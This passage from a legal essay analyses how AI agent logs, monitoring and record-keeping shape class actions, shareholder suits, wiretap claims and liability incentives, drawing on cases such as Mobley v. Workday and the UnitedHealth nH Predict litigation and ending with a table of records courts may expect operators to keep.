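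The billing agent might have marked another 100,000 accounts for the fee before an employee noticed and cancelled the charges. Under *TransUnion*, those customers probably couldn't recover damages in federal court, so catching the error early would have made the class smaller. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a judge can certify a damages class that includes some uninjured people. It agreed to consider the question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in June 2025.

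### How logs help each side

If every wrong charge came from the same model version following the same instruction, the agent's settings and 400,000 similar log entries could prove the cause for every customer. Monitoring is also a common question, since the company presumably monitored the agent the same way for all customers.

Suppose the agent made 20,000 wrong charges a day for 20 days, and an alert at the end of the third day went to a mailbox nobody read. The log would identify 340,000 customers whom the agent wrongly charged after the alert, for a total of $11.9 million. The answer to whether a careful company would have read the alert would be the same for all of these customers.

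These customers may not need to prove carelessness, though. Charging a fee that a customer doesn't owe is normally a breach of contract, however closely the company watched its agent. The company still has a reason to monitor, because each day of delay adds $700,000 to what it may have to repay. Without a class action, the company would have kept most of that money.

Logs can also give a judge reason to split or narrow a class. They might show that the agent charged 250,000 customers because it misread an instruction and 70,000 because it repeated a payment after a connection failed. The other 80,000 had chatted with the agent about an extra service, and some of them may have agreed to buy it. A judge could make each of the first two groups a subclass but might leave out the third, because someone would have to read each conversation to learn who agreed.

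Claims about what an agent said are harder to bring as a class than claims about what it charged. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about a refund. If an airline's agent worded its answer differently for each of a thousand customers, the airline could argue that some answers were correct and that some customers hadn't relied on them.

If the company kept no logs, its payment records would still show whom the agent had charged, but perhaps not why. Plaintiffs could find some support in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so the workers' expert timed a sample of them on video and estimated averages of 18 to about 21 minutes a day, depending on the department. The Supreme Court let the class rely on those averages, partly because Tyson had broken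 a legal duty to keep records. Most agent operators have no such duty, and the Court did not approve sampling in every class action.

Without the logs, the company would also struggle to show that the charges had different causes. But the plaintiffs have the burden of justifying a class. If an agent gave bad advice over the phone and nobody kept a record of the calls, there might be no practical way to find the people who received it.

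### *Mobley v. Workday*

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have certified a class over an autonomous agent's actions. The nearest cases involve AI that evaluates people, and the most closely watched is *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for over 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him proceed with an amended one, which argued that Workday was legally the employers' "agent", meaning that it acted on their behalf. Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, and that a company shouldn't escape liability by handing a decision to someone else or to AI. This allows applicants to sue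 one software supplier for what happened at hundreds of employers.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim against Workday. A collective action covers only people who opt in, and at this stage Mobley didn't have to show that common questions predominated. Judge Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a single policy, so she could decide for all the older applicants together whether it put them at a disadvantage. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period at issue, but Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

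It seemed possible to find the right people through Workday's records. The company acknowledged that it could see which employers had turned on its AI features and, with an employer's consent, the score one of those features had given an applicant.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to pursue those records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) came two days before their motion for class certification was due. Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had subpoenaed none of them. She questioned whether they could adequately represent the class, as Rule 23 requires, and cancelled the motion deadline.

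In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler limited what the plaintiffs suing Workday could get in discovery. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also found that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, even though it hosted the data and could release it under a court order. Some employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. People harmed by an AI agent could easily face the same problem when they seek data from an operator and its supplier. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same AI tools to hire.

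Mobley's side also had some success in June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The plaintiffs have now asked her to certify nationwide classes under Rule 23.

On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed AI features, that each employer configures them, and that there is "no evidence" the software ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same results from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, this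 weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections, although the plaintiffs' own reports are a poor substitute for data on everyone who applied. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

A company running one agent with one configuration would find it harder to argue that every case is different. But *Mobley* also shows how missing records can help a defendant. If nobody can tell which applicants the AI scored, the plaintiffs may be unable to proceed as a collective, because there is no legal presumption that it scored them all.

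### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used the program in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

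*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes posts that went viral in September 2026, in which people claimed that the program had a 90% error rate. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won over 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those who do probably have unusually strong cases, so their success rate is weak evidence of how many other denials were wrong.

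The judge dismissed several claims but kept those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Because every member received much the same promise, a class is easier to justify. If an operator's standard terms promise that a person reviews its agent's decisions, its customers would share a similar common question.

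UnitedHealth wanted to limit initial discovery to the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), so the company had to start producing evidence about the whole proposed class before the court had certified it.

In March 2026, Elkins ruled on what that evidence should include. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and to name the board's members. The company had argued that oversight was irrelevant to a contract claim. It must also explain how the program works. To let the plaintiffs compare its practices before and after it adopted the program, it must produce policies going back to January 2017,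 two and a half years before it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins did not require the company to produce the source code or underlying data. Plaintiffs may therefore be able to get an operator's records of who supervised an agent more easily than the internal workings of the model.

The plaintiffs also have a way to calculate damages without examining each patient's medical needs. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they describe a "price premium", the extra amount that members allegedly paid for insurance because they didn't know about UnitedHealth's conduct. Customers who paid extra for human supervision of an agent could try the same calculation if the supervision didn't exist.

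Their motion for class certification was due on December 31, 2026, under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That date may have changed, because the September *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended an earlier deadline and required the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a similar case in California, is at about the same stage. The news organisation ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a program had marked for denial. An operator's approval log could show that its human reviewers were approving an agent's actions too fast to have read them. The plaintiffs' certification motion was due on October 15, and the *Minute Order* (2026) gives Cigna until December 23 to oppose it.

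### Data breaches as a model

Lawyers have much more experience with class actions over data breaches than over errors by AI agents. A breach usually involves one security system and one attack. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal information was exposed, so the company itself compiles a list of likely class members. No general law requires an operator to notify everyone whom its agent has overcharged or misinformed, so lawyers may never hear about the error.

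Most data breach cases settle, including those against Target, so judges have certified few classes over a company's objection. In one exception, a judge certified a class of Marriott customers after hackers stole their data from the reservation system for its Starwood hotels. A federal appeals court threw out that certification in June 2025 because members of Starwood's loyalty programme had agreed to terms that barred class actions.

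### Arbitration clauses and mass arbitration

Such a class waiver is the main barrier to class actions against operators. Companies usually combine it with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. California law often treated class waivers in such cases as unfair, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode that rule. The billing company could probably use a similar clause to stop a class action over its $35 charges.

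An operator would have to show that customers had agreed to the arbitration clause. Bot Mutiny notes that xAI failed to send one lawsuit over automatic renewals to arbitration because the notice on its sign-up page wasn't conspicuous enough. These clauses can also divide a class. In an antitrust case brought by healthcare providers, UnitedHealth (2026) told the court that claims against it by three of the five named plaintiffs were on hold for arbitration. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2026), the defendants argue that absent class members' claims also belong in arbitration, at least in part.

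Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once. Companies often agree to pay most of the arbitration fees, which costs little if few people file. DoorDash faced nearly $12 million in fees when about 6,000 of its couriers filed claims, and it refused to pay. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them. If only 10,000 of the billing company's customers filed, at $1,500 in fees per claim, the company would owe $15 million, more than the whole class lost, before any arbitrator had considered the charges.

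Many companies have rewritten their terms so that arbitrators handle similar claims in batches. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one such scheme because it was unfair to customers. Mass arbitration is a weak way to set monitoring standards even when it works, because the results are usually private and don't bind anyone else. But arbitration clauses don't stop state attorneys general from suing.

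EU rules on unfair contract terms make it hard to bind consumers to arbitration in advance. Under the Representative Actions Directive (2020), approved consumer organisations can ask for injunctions and compensation on behalf of a group. These organisations can sue over breaches of the AI Act, so they may eventually be able to enforce its logging and monitoring duties when a breach harms consumers.

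### Directors' duty to have a reporting system

An agent's failure can also cost the operator's shareholders money. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors or executives on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company (Potter 2026, *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). An arbitration clause in a customer's contract does not affect such a suit.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts recognise a duty of oversight named after *In re Caremark* (1996). Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. The plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and most of these claims fail early.

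*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known exception. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The plaintiff had used a shareholder's right to inspect company records, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court inferred from those gaps that the board had no reporting system, and let the claim proceed. Missing records can therefore count against directors even when no statute required those records.

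A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular safety reports. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

For a company whose main product is an AI agent, serious failures by the agent are probably as central a risk as contaminated ice cream was for Blue Bell. Its directors would be wise to require regular reports on these failures and to record what they discussed. They wouldn't have to keep or read individual logs. A retailer's refund agent is a much smaller part of its business, so a court is unlikely to expect the board to give it the same attention.

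Cybersecurity cases suggest the claim would be difficult even against an AI company. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose hacked update had reached up to 18,000 customers. The board had apparently gone more than two years without a cybersecurity briefing, but it had assigned the subject to committees, and the judge did not find bad faith. He also doubted that directors could be liable under *Caremark* for a business risk when the company had not broken the law. That argument would protect a board less if its company's AI agents illegally broke into other companies' computers.

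A pending case against UnitedHealth's directors and executives alleges a more deliberate failure. The *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed by a Swedish fund manager and Rhode Island's public pension system, alleges breaches of duty between 2021 and 2025. Hughes (2026) reports in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* that the plaintiffs accuse the company of ignoring security lapses before the attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare and of shutting down an internal audit of its Medicare billing. Potter adds that the audit had allegedly found $200 million in unsupported diagnoses. If the allegations are true, closing the audit may be worse for the defendants than never having started it, because it suggests they knew about the problem.

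### Securities class actions

Investors can also sue for their own losses if a company misled them and its share price fell when the truth came out. These suits avoid some of the problems that consumers face. Investors would normally need individual evidence that each of them relied on a false statement. But if the shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflected the statement and that everyone who bought at that price relied on the statement.

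The consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA) counted 87 securities class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and March 2026. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) shows that filings rose from 9 in 2023 to 23 in 2024, then fell to 21 in 2025, with another 7 in the first quarter of 2026. AI-related cases made up 4% of all securities class actions in 2023 and 10% in 2025.

Few of these cases seem to concern safeguards. In 67 of them, investors complained about statements on AI's commercial performance or the demand for it. In 37, they alleged "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. In 25, they alleged that a company hid AI's limitations or failures, and in 24, that it disclosed AI risks inadequately. Some cases fall into more than one of these categories.

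Those last two categories fit agents best. A company might warn investors that its agents "could" delete customers' data when its logs show that they already have. The logs would help prove that the warning was misleading and, if anyone had reported the deletions to executives, that the executives knew. A specific claim, such as that people approve every payment an agent makes, is much riskier than a general statement that the company takes safety seriously, because courts often dismiss such general statements as too vague to mislead investors.

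Investors usually have to find their evidence without discovery, because a federal statute pauses it until the judge rules on the motion to dismiss. They depend on former employees, news reports and public filings. An agent failure that customers can see is therefore more likely to lead to a successful complaint than one that appears only in the company's logs.

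## Why liability can also discourage monitoring

A lawyer who has read about Target's ignored warnings or Knight Capital's 97 emails might reasonably wonder whether a client would face less legal risk with fewer alerts.

Ramakrishnan thinks that discouraging monitoring is a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits to govern AI. A company that studies the risks of its product can cite that work as proof of reasonable care. But the same record may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages in addition to compensation. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for problems with their products, and the risk of lawsuits gives them another. Makers of cars and chemicals at least face regulators that can force them to test or disclose. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have no comparable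 regulator, so they have even less reason to look for problems.

Strict liability wouldn't solve this. A developer can offer a model over the internet, where it can log what users do, or publish it for anyone to run. If a criminal uses the published version in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model he used, so the developer has a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. A jury in a negligence case could hold that choice against the developer, but strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so nothing offsets the advantage of leaving less evidence. Operators face a smaller version of this choice when they decide whether to run an agent on a supplier's servers, which may store its transcripts, or on a laptop that may lose them.

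### Arlen's model

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) applies this argument to companies whose employees commit crimes. Monitoring reduces what a company has to pay by preventing some crimes, but increases it by making the remaining crimes more likely to be detected. If the company is liable for every detected crime and the second effect is larger, it will save money by monitoring less.

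The hypothetical operator from the Hand test example could easily end up in this position. Its agent has four harmful runs a year, each costing someone else $150,000, and a $180,000 monitor would prevent 60% of them. Suppose the operator is strictly liable, and victims can prove 35% of their losses without the monitor's records and 90% with them.

| | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm to other people | $600,000 | $240,000 |
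| Share that victims can prove | 35% | 90% |
| Expected damages | $210,000 | $216,000 |
| Cost of the monitor | $0 | $180,000 |
| Operator's total cost | $210,000 | $396,000 |

The monitor would prevent $360,000 of harm, but the operator would be better off without it even if it were free. The monitor fails to stop 40% of the harmful runs, so the operator can expect to pay more in damages whenever monitoring makes a loss more than two and a half times as likely to be provable.

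A negligence rule gives a better result if courts can recognise a careful operator. An operator with the monitor would owe nothing for the remaining harm, so it would pay $180,000 instead of $210,000 and would buy the monitor. But if there were a 20% chance that juries would wrongly find it careless, it would expect another $43,200 in damages, for a total of $223,200, and going without the monitor would again be cheaper. Vague standards of care can therefore discourage monitoring even under a negligence rule.

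Employees behave better under monitoring partly because they fear losing their jobs. An AI agent has no job to lose, so monitoring it prevents harm only if a person or some software stops the run or fixes the cause. A log that nobody reads doesn't prevent harm, and its main effect on the operator's liability is to change what each side can prove. Arlen's argument therefore applies most strongly to unread logs, at least when the operator expects them to count against it. An operator that expects its logs to clear it has an incentive to keep them, which the table leaves out.

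Coffee (2022) describes critics who similarly argue that harsh penalties for corporate crime make it far more costly for a company to discover and report wrongdoing. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, may discourage monitoring within professional firms. These are theories about people, and showing whether businesses that run agents respond the same way would take other evidence.

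### Warnings that create a duty to act

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother, then six people at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT conversations in June 2025. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recounts that OpenAI staff reviewed them and suspended her account. They did not tell the police, because the company required an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others before doing so.

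British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on September 21 over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The suit cites whistleblowers who said that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Altman has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police, according to WFTV.

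The suit is about a chatbot, but it shows how monitoring can produce evidence for a claim. If OpenAI had never scanned these conversations, the province could not cite a flag or an overruled recommendation. British Columbia's attorney general told Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, that OpenAI refused to share the conversations. The province still lacks them, but discovery may force OpenAI to hand them over.

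The closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior thinks a similar duty could apply to AI companies. She concedes that too broad a duty might lead companies to avoid monitoring altogether so that they have no knowledge to act on, but she expects courts to reject willful blindness as a defense.

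The words "should determine" reduce the incentive not to look, but less for an AI company than for a therapist, who has to listen to the patient anyway. The company can choose not to read its users' conversations, and a court would have to decide that it had a duty to look before applying that standard.

Lior's later article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), suggests a narrow duty to warn that would apply only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag. That would limit false alarms and protect privacy, but it would also give companies a reason to cut back on human review. Lior cites the case of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself in October 2025 after what his father describes as a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. His father alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it. If nobody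 at Google reviewed those flags, the narrow duty would not apply.

Operators of AI agents have less to gain from ignorance. Van Rootselaar committed the violence herself, whereas a retailer whose agent pays the wrong account has caused the loss through its own system. A court can hold the retailer liable for what it should have noticed, even if it wasn't monitoring the agent. Not knowing might still protect the retailer from punitive damages, which generally require something worse than carelessness.

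### Recording as a legal wrong

California's wiretapping law generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. An operator whose phone agent recorded 10,000 such calls without consent could in theory owe $50 million. That risk could discourage an operator from recording calls, even if the log would cost only $20,000 a year.

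In *Ambriz v. Google*, a proposed class action, callers allege that Google's customer-service AI secretly transcribed and analysed their conversations with businesses. Those businesses included Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. Because the businesses were parties to the calls, the dispute was partly over whether Google was an outsider listening in or had only supplied a tool, like the maker of a tape recorder. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in February 2025. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), it was enough at that stage that Google was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

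The parties were arguing over another motion to dismiss in August 2026. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' argument that Google can't rely on the privacy policies of the companies people phoned to show consent. This matters to any operator whose agent runs on another company's software, because the operator's privacy notice might not cover that supplier.

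A customer who phoned Domino's for a pizza has brought a similar suit against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant handled the call. A federal judge let the suit proceed in August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025). The National Law Review's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains that ConverseNow could have used the calls to improve its software.

Some of these claims are directly about monitoring tools. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a ruling that an outside company's undisclosed use of phrase-spotting and sentiment detection was enough to plead eavesdropping. An operator might use those same tools to notice that its agent was upsetting customers. The risk depends heavily on which law applies. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, which the plaintiff had brought only under the federal wiretap law.

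In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to written conversations as well as calls. It requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Under these rules, the possibility of a future lawsuit is a weak reason to store every customer's conversations indefinitely.

These laws mostly restrict logging rather than prevent it. An operator can announce the recording and the supplier's role at the start of a call. It can also use software to remove names and card numbers before it stores a transcript. A supplier's promise not to use the recordings may be inadequate if the supplier is still able to use them, as Goodwin (2025) warns, so storing them on the operator's own systems is safer. Much of an agent's log, such as the commands it ran and the permissions it had, contains no conversation.

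Deleting logs quickly also protects privacy, but it removes evidence. The retailer in the 200-day example lost the relevant log because of its 30-day limit, which was reasonable. However, the GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, so a short retention period doesn't have to prevent a litigation hold.

### Investigations after an accident

In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate, and the bank argued that Mandiant's report was confidential because the lawyers had commissioned it for litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing. Mandiant already had a contract with Capital One for much the same work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its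 accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar report even if nobody had sued.

There is good evidence that lawyers changed their advice after the ruling. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. About half of the 23 lawyers said they normally told investigators not to write a final report. One estimated that the share of cases producing a written report had fallen from about 75% before *Capital One* to 25% or less. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

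Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be explained in writing. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing, in case the client ignored a few of them and suffered another breach. Investigators complained that without written recommendations, technical staff had nothing to show managers when asking for money to fix the problem.

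The study relies on interviews and didn't count reports before and after the ruling. It also mostly concerns documents that people write, which are much easier to avoid creating than automatic logs. The companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), also uses 69 expert interviews, so it probably doesn't independently confirm the findings.

The effect on precautions before a breach seems smaller. Some interviewees worried that the threat of disclosure could discourage good security, but they generally believed that the benefits of good security "dramatically outweighed" the risk of creating documents that plaintiffs could use, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). If AI agent operators think the same way, the fear of lawsuits will discourage them from writing down what went wrong more than from monitoring.

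The evidence for the other pressures is thinner. The existence of the wiretap suits doesn't show that any operator has stopped recording because of them. Lior's prediction that a duty to warn would reduce monitoring is plausible, but it is only a prediction. Lawsuits can also increase what the public knows. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that plaintiffs' lawyers have helped start car recalls through their own investigations.

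An operator can protect some of its analysis by having lawyers direct the inquiry. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) acknowledges that courts have narrowed this protection. It suggests that outside lawyers hire the investigator, that the work differ from the investigator's ordinary services, and that the company limit who sees the results. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* discusses the 2021 *Clark Hill* case, in which a judge found a breach report unprotected because its true objective was to get cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice.

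Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an operator can't hide an agent's transcript by sending it to a lawyer. And if only a few people are allowed to read the analysis, that might exclude the engineers who could fix the agent.

If a company takes a step after an accident that would have made the accident less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using that step to prove negligence. For example, Railway made database deletions reversible for 48 hours after the PocketOS incident. A rental firm suing Railway in federal court could not use that change to prove that Railway had been careless, but could use it to rebut a claim by Railway that such a delay had been impossible.

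The rule only limits what evidence can be used in court, so the firm could still get documents about the change through discovery. Many courts also refuse to extend the rule to the investigation that led to a repair. It also doesn't protect an operator that installs a monitor after one accident and then ignores the monitor's alert before the next one.

### Lower penalties for companies that look

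In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman try to solve the problem raised in Arlen's earlier article by recommending high penalties for companies, with a large reduction for those that monitor, investigate and report wrongdoing. A company that did all three would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, because if it paid nothing, it would have too little reason to cut back on a harmful activity. With a 90% chance of detection, it would pay about $167,000 for each detected $150,000 loss, so over many losses it would pay for all the harm it caused.

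If operators without a monitor had to pay triple damages, the hypothetical operator would expect to pay $630,000 without one. Buying the monitor would bring its total cost to $420,000, including penalties, so it would buy one.

Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about intentional wrongs by employees and left open how their scheme would work in private lawsuits, where high damages might attract frivolous claims. American law has tried partial versions of such a scheme. Federal sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes since 1991, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states had made companies' environmental audits privileged. Arlen and Kraakman thought both approaches gave companies poor incentives to monitor and report. However, Short and Toffel (2008) found that industrial sites were more likely to report their own environmental violations if they had immunity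 for doing so, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them.

Under ordinary damages rules, an American operator normally owes the same compensation whether it finds its agent's mistake and tells the customer or the customer finds the mistake first.

A safe harbour like Ohio's for data breaches could change that. Recent AI proposals have mostly focused on protecting developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some claims over AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, if they publish information about the tools, including known failures. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given developers a defence to some injury claims if a private body had certified their models. Neither proposal would do much to protect a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds.

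A safe harbour for operators would have to require more than a written monitoring policy. Arlen opposes making a compliance programme a complete defence, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. Reducing liability for operators that detect a failure themselves, report it promptly and hand over the log would be closer to what she and Kraakman proposed.

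Schwarcz and colleagues would instead keep a company's investigation of a cyberattack confidential, whether or not lawyers ran it, but require the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for agents might require an operator to hand over the transcript while letting its engineers discuss the mistake in private. This seems better than the current rules, under which the operator may also have to hand over the engineers' discussion and so has a reason not to put it in writing.

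### Regulation in advance

Ramakrishnan also considers increasing liability for failing to look for harm. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts. Legislators could penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, which would be a much harsher version of *The T.J. Hooper*.

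He doubts that these measures would be enough, because extra damages mean little to a company already facing bankruptcy. Such a company might even take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants the law to require developers of the most advanced models to investigate their risks, with independent experts or officials checking the work before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he had argued that this kind of regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

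His argument is weaker for ordinary operators. He worries about developers largely because hardly anyone else has the expertise and access to find out what their models might do. A retailer's customers can often tell for themselves when a refund is wrong, and the retailer's mistakes are unlikely to cost more than it owns.

A law requiring operators to keep certain logs would still help with the problem in Arlen's model, because an operator could no longer lawfully reduce its exposure by refusing to keep them. If an operator broke that law, some courts might shift the burden of proof to the operator, as the Florida court did over the missing surgical notes. A requirement that operators watch their agents would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can easily check that a log exists but can less easily tell whether anyone paid attention to it.

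## The records courts may come to expect

American courts have not yet settled which records a careful operator of AI agents should keep. A judge deciding this would probably look at what the law already requires in similar fields, what standards bodies recommend, and what other operators do.

The most detailed recommendations are in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement of the first version, describes the framework as guidance, so an operator can ignore it without breaking the law.

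The main international standards bodies are working on logging standards for AI systems in general. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard, lists events that should be logged, such as software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and interventions by people. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that this draft had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard was at an earlier stage. The European draft should support the AI Act's logging duties, and it covers events for deployers to monitor, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*.

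According to the international draft, logging costs money, can slow a system down, and involves some guesswork, because developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". An operator could cite that line to excuse a gap in the logs from an agent's first weeks, but the excuse would be weak if the operator never changed the logging settings after the agent's first mistake.

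The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in early 2026 it published a concept paper on how to identify agents, control their access and keep track of what they do. A plaintiff could use the paper to show that the problem was well known, but it doesn't yet tell operators which records to keep.

Finance and health care already have binding record-keeping rules. The SEC requires stockbrokers to keep records of customers' orders and their own business communications for at least three years, and an agent that places trades or emails clients creates such records. Federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, require hospitals and health insurers to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, monitor that activity by reviewing the records regularly, and document security incidents and their outcomes.

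### Nine records

In the last column of this table, "law" means a statute or regulation requires the record from at least some operators or developers. "Guidance" means a standard or government framework recommends it, and "argument" means mainly scholars and lawyers have asked for it.

| Record | Legal question it helps answer | Usual holder | How firm the expectation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and model version | Causation; foreseeability, if that version had known faults | Operator; developer | Guidance |
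| Instructions and configuration | Breach | Operator; developer, for the product's built-in instructions | Guidance on reviewing changes; argument for keeping the full text |
| Permissions granted | Breach; foreseeability | Operator; the service the agent can reach | Guidance |
| Tool calls and results | Causation; damage | Operator; vendors | Law for some work in finance and health; guidance elsewhere |
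| Human approvals | Breach | Operator | Guidance |
| Alerts and what people did about them | Foreseeability; breach | Operator; monitoring vendor | Law for the security of patient data; guidance elsewhere |
| Pre-deployment tests | Foreseeability; breach | Developer; operator | Guidance |
| Incident reports | Damage; foreseeability of a repeat | Operator; sometimes a regulator | Law in health care and for the largest AI developers; argument elsewhere |
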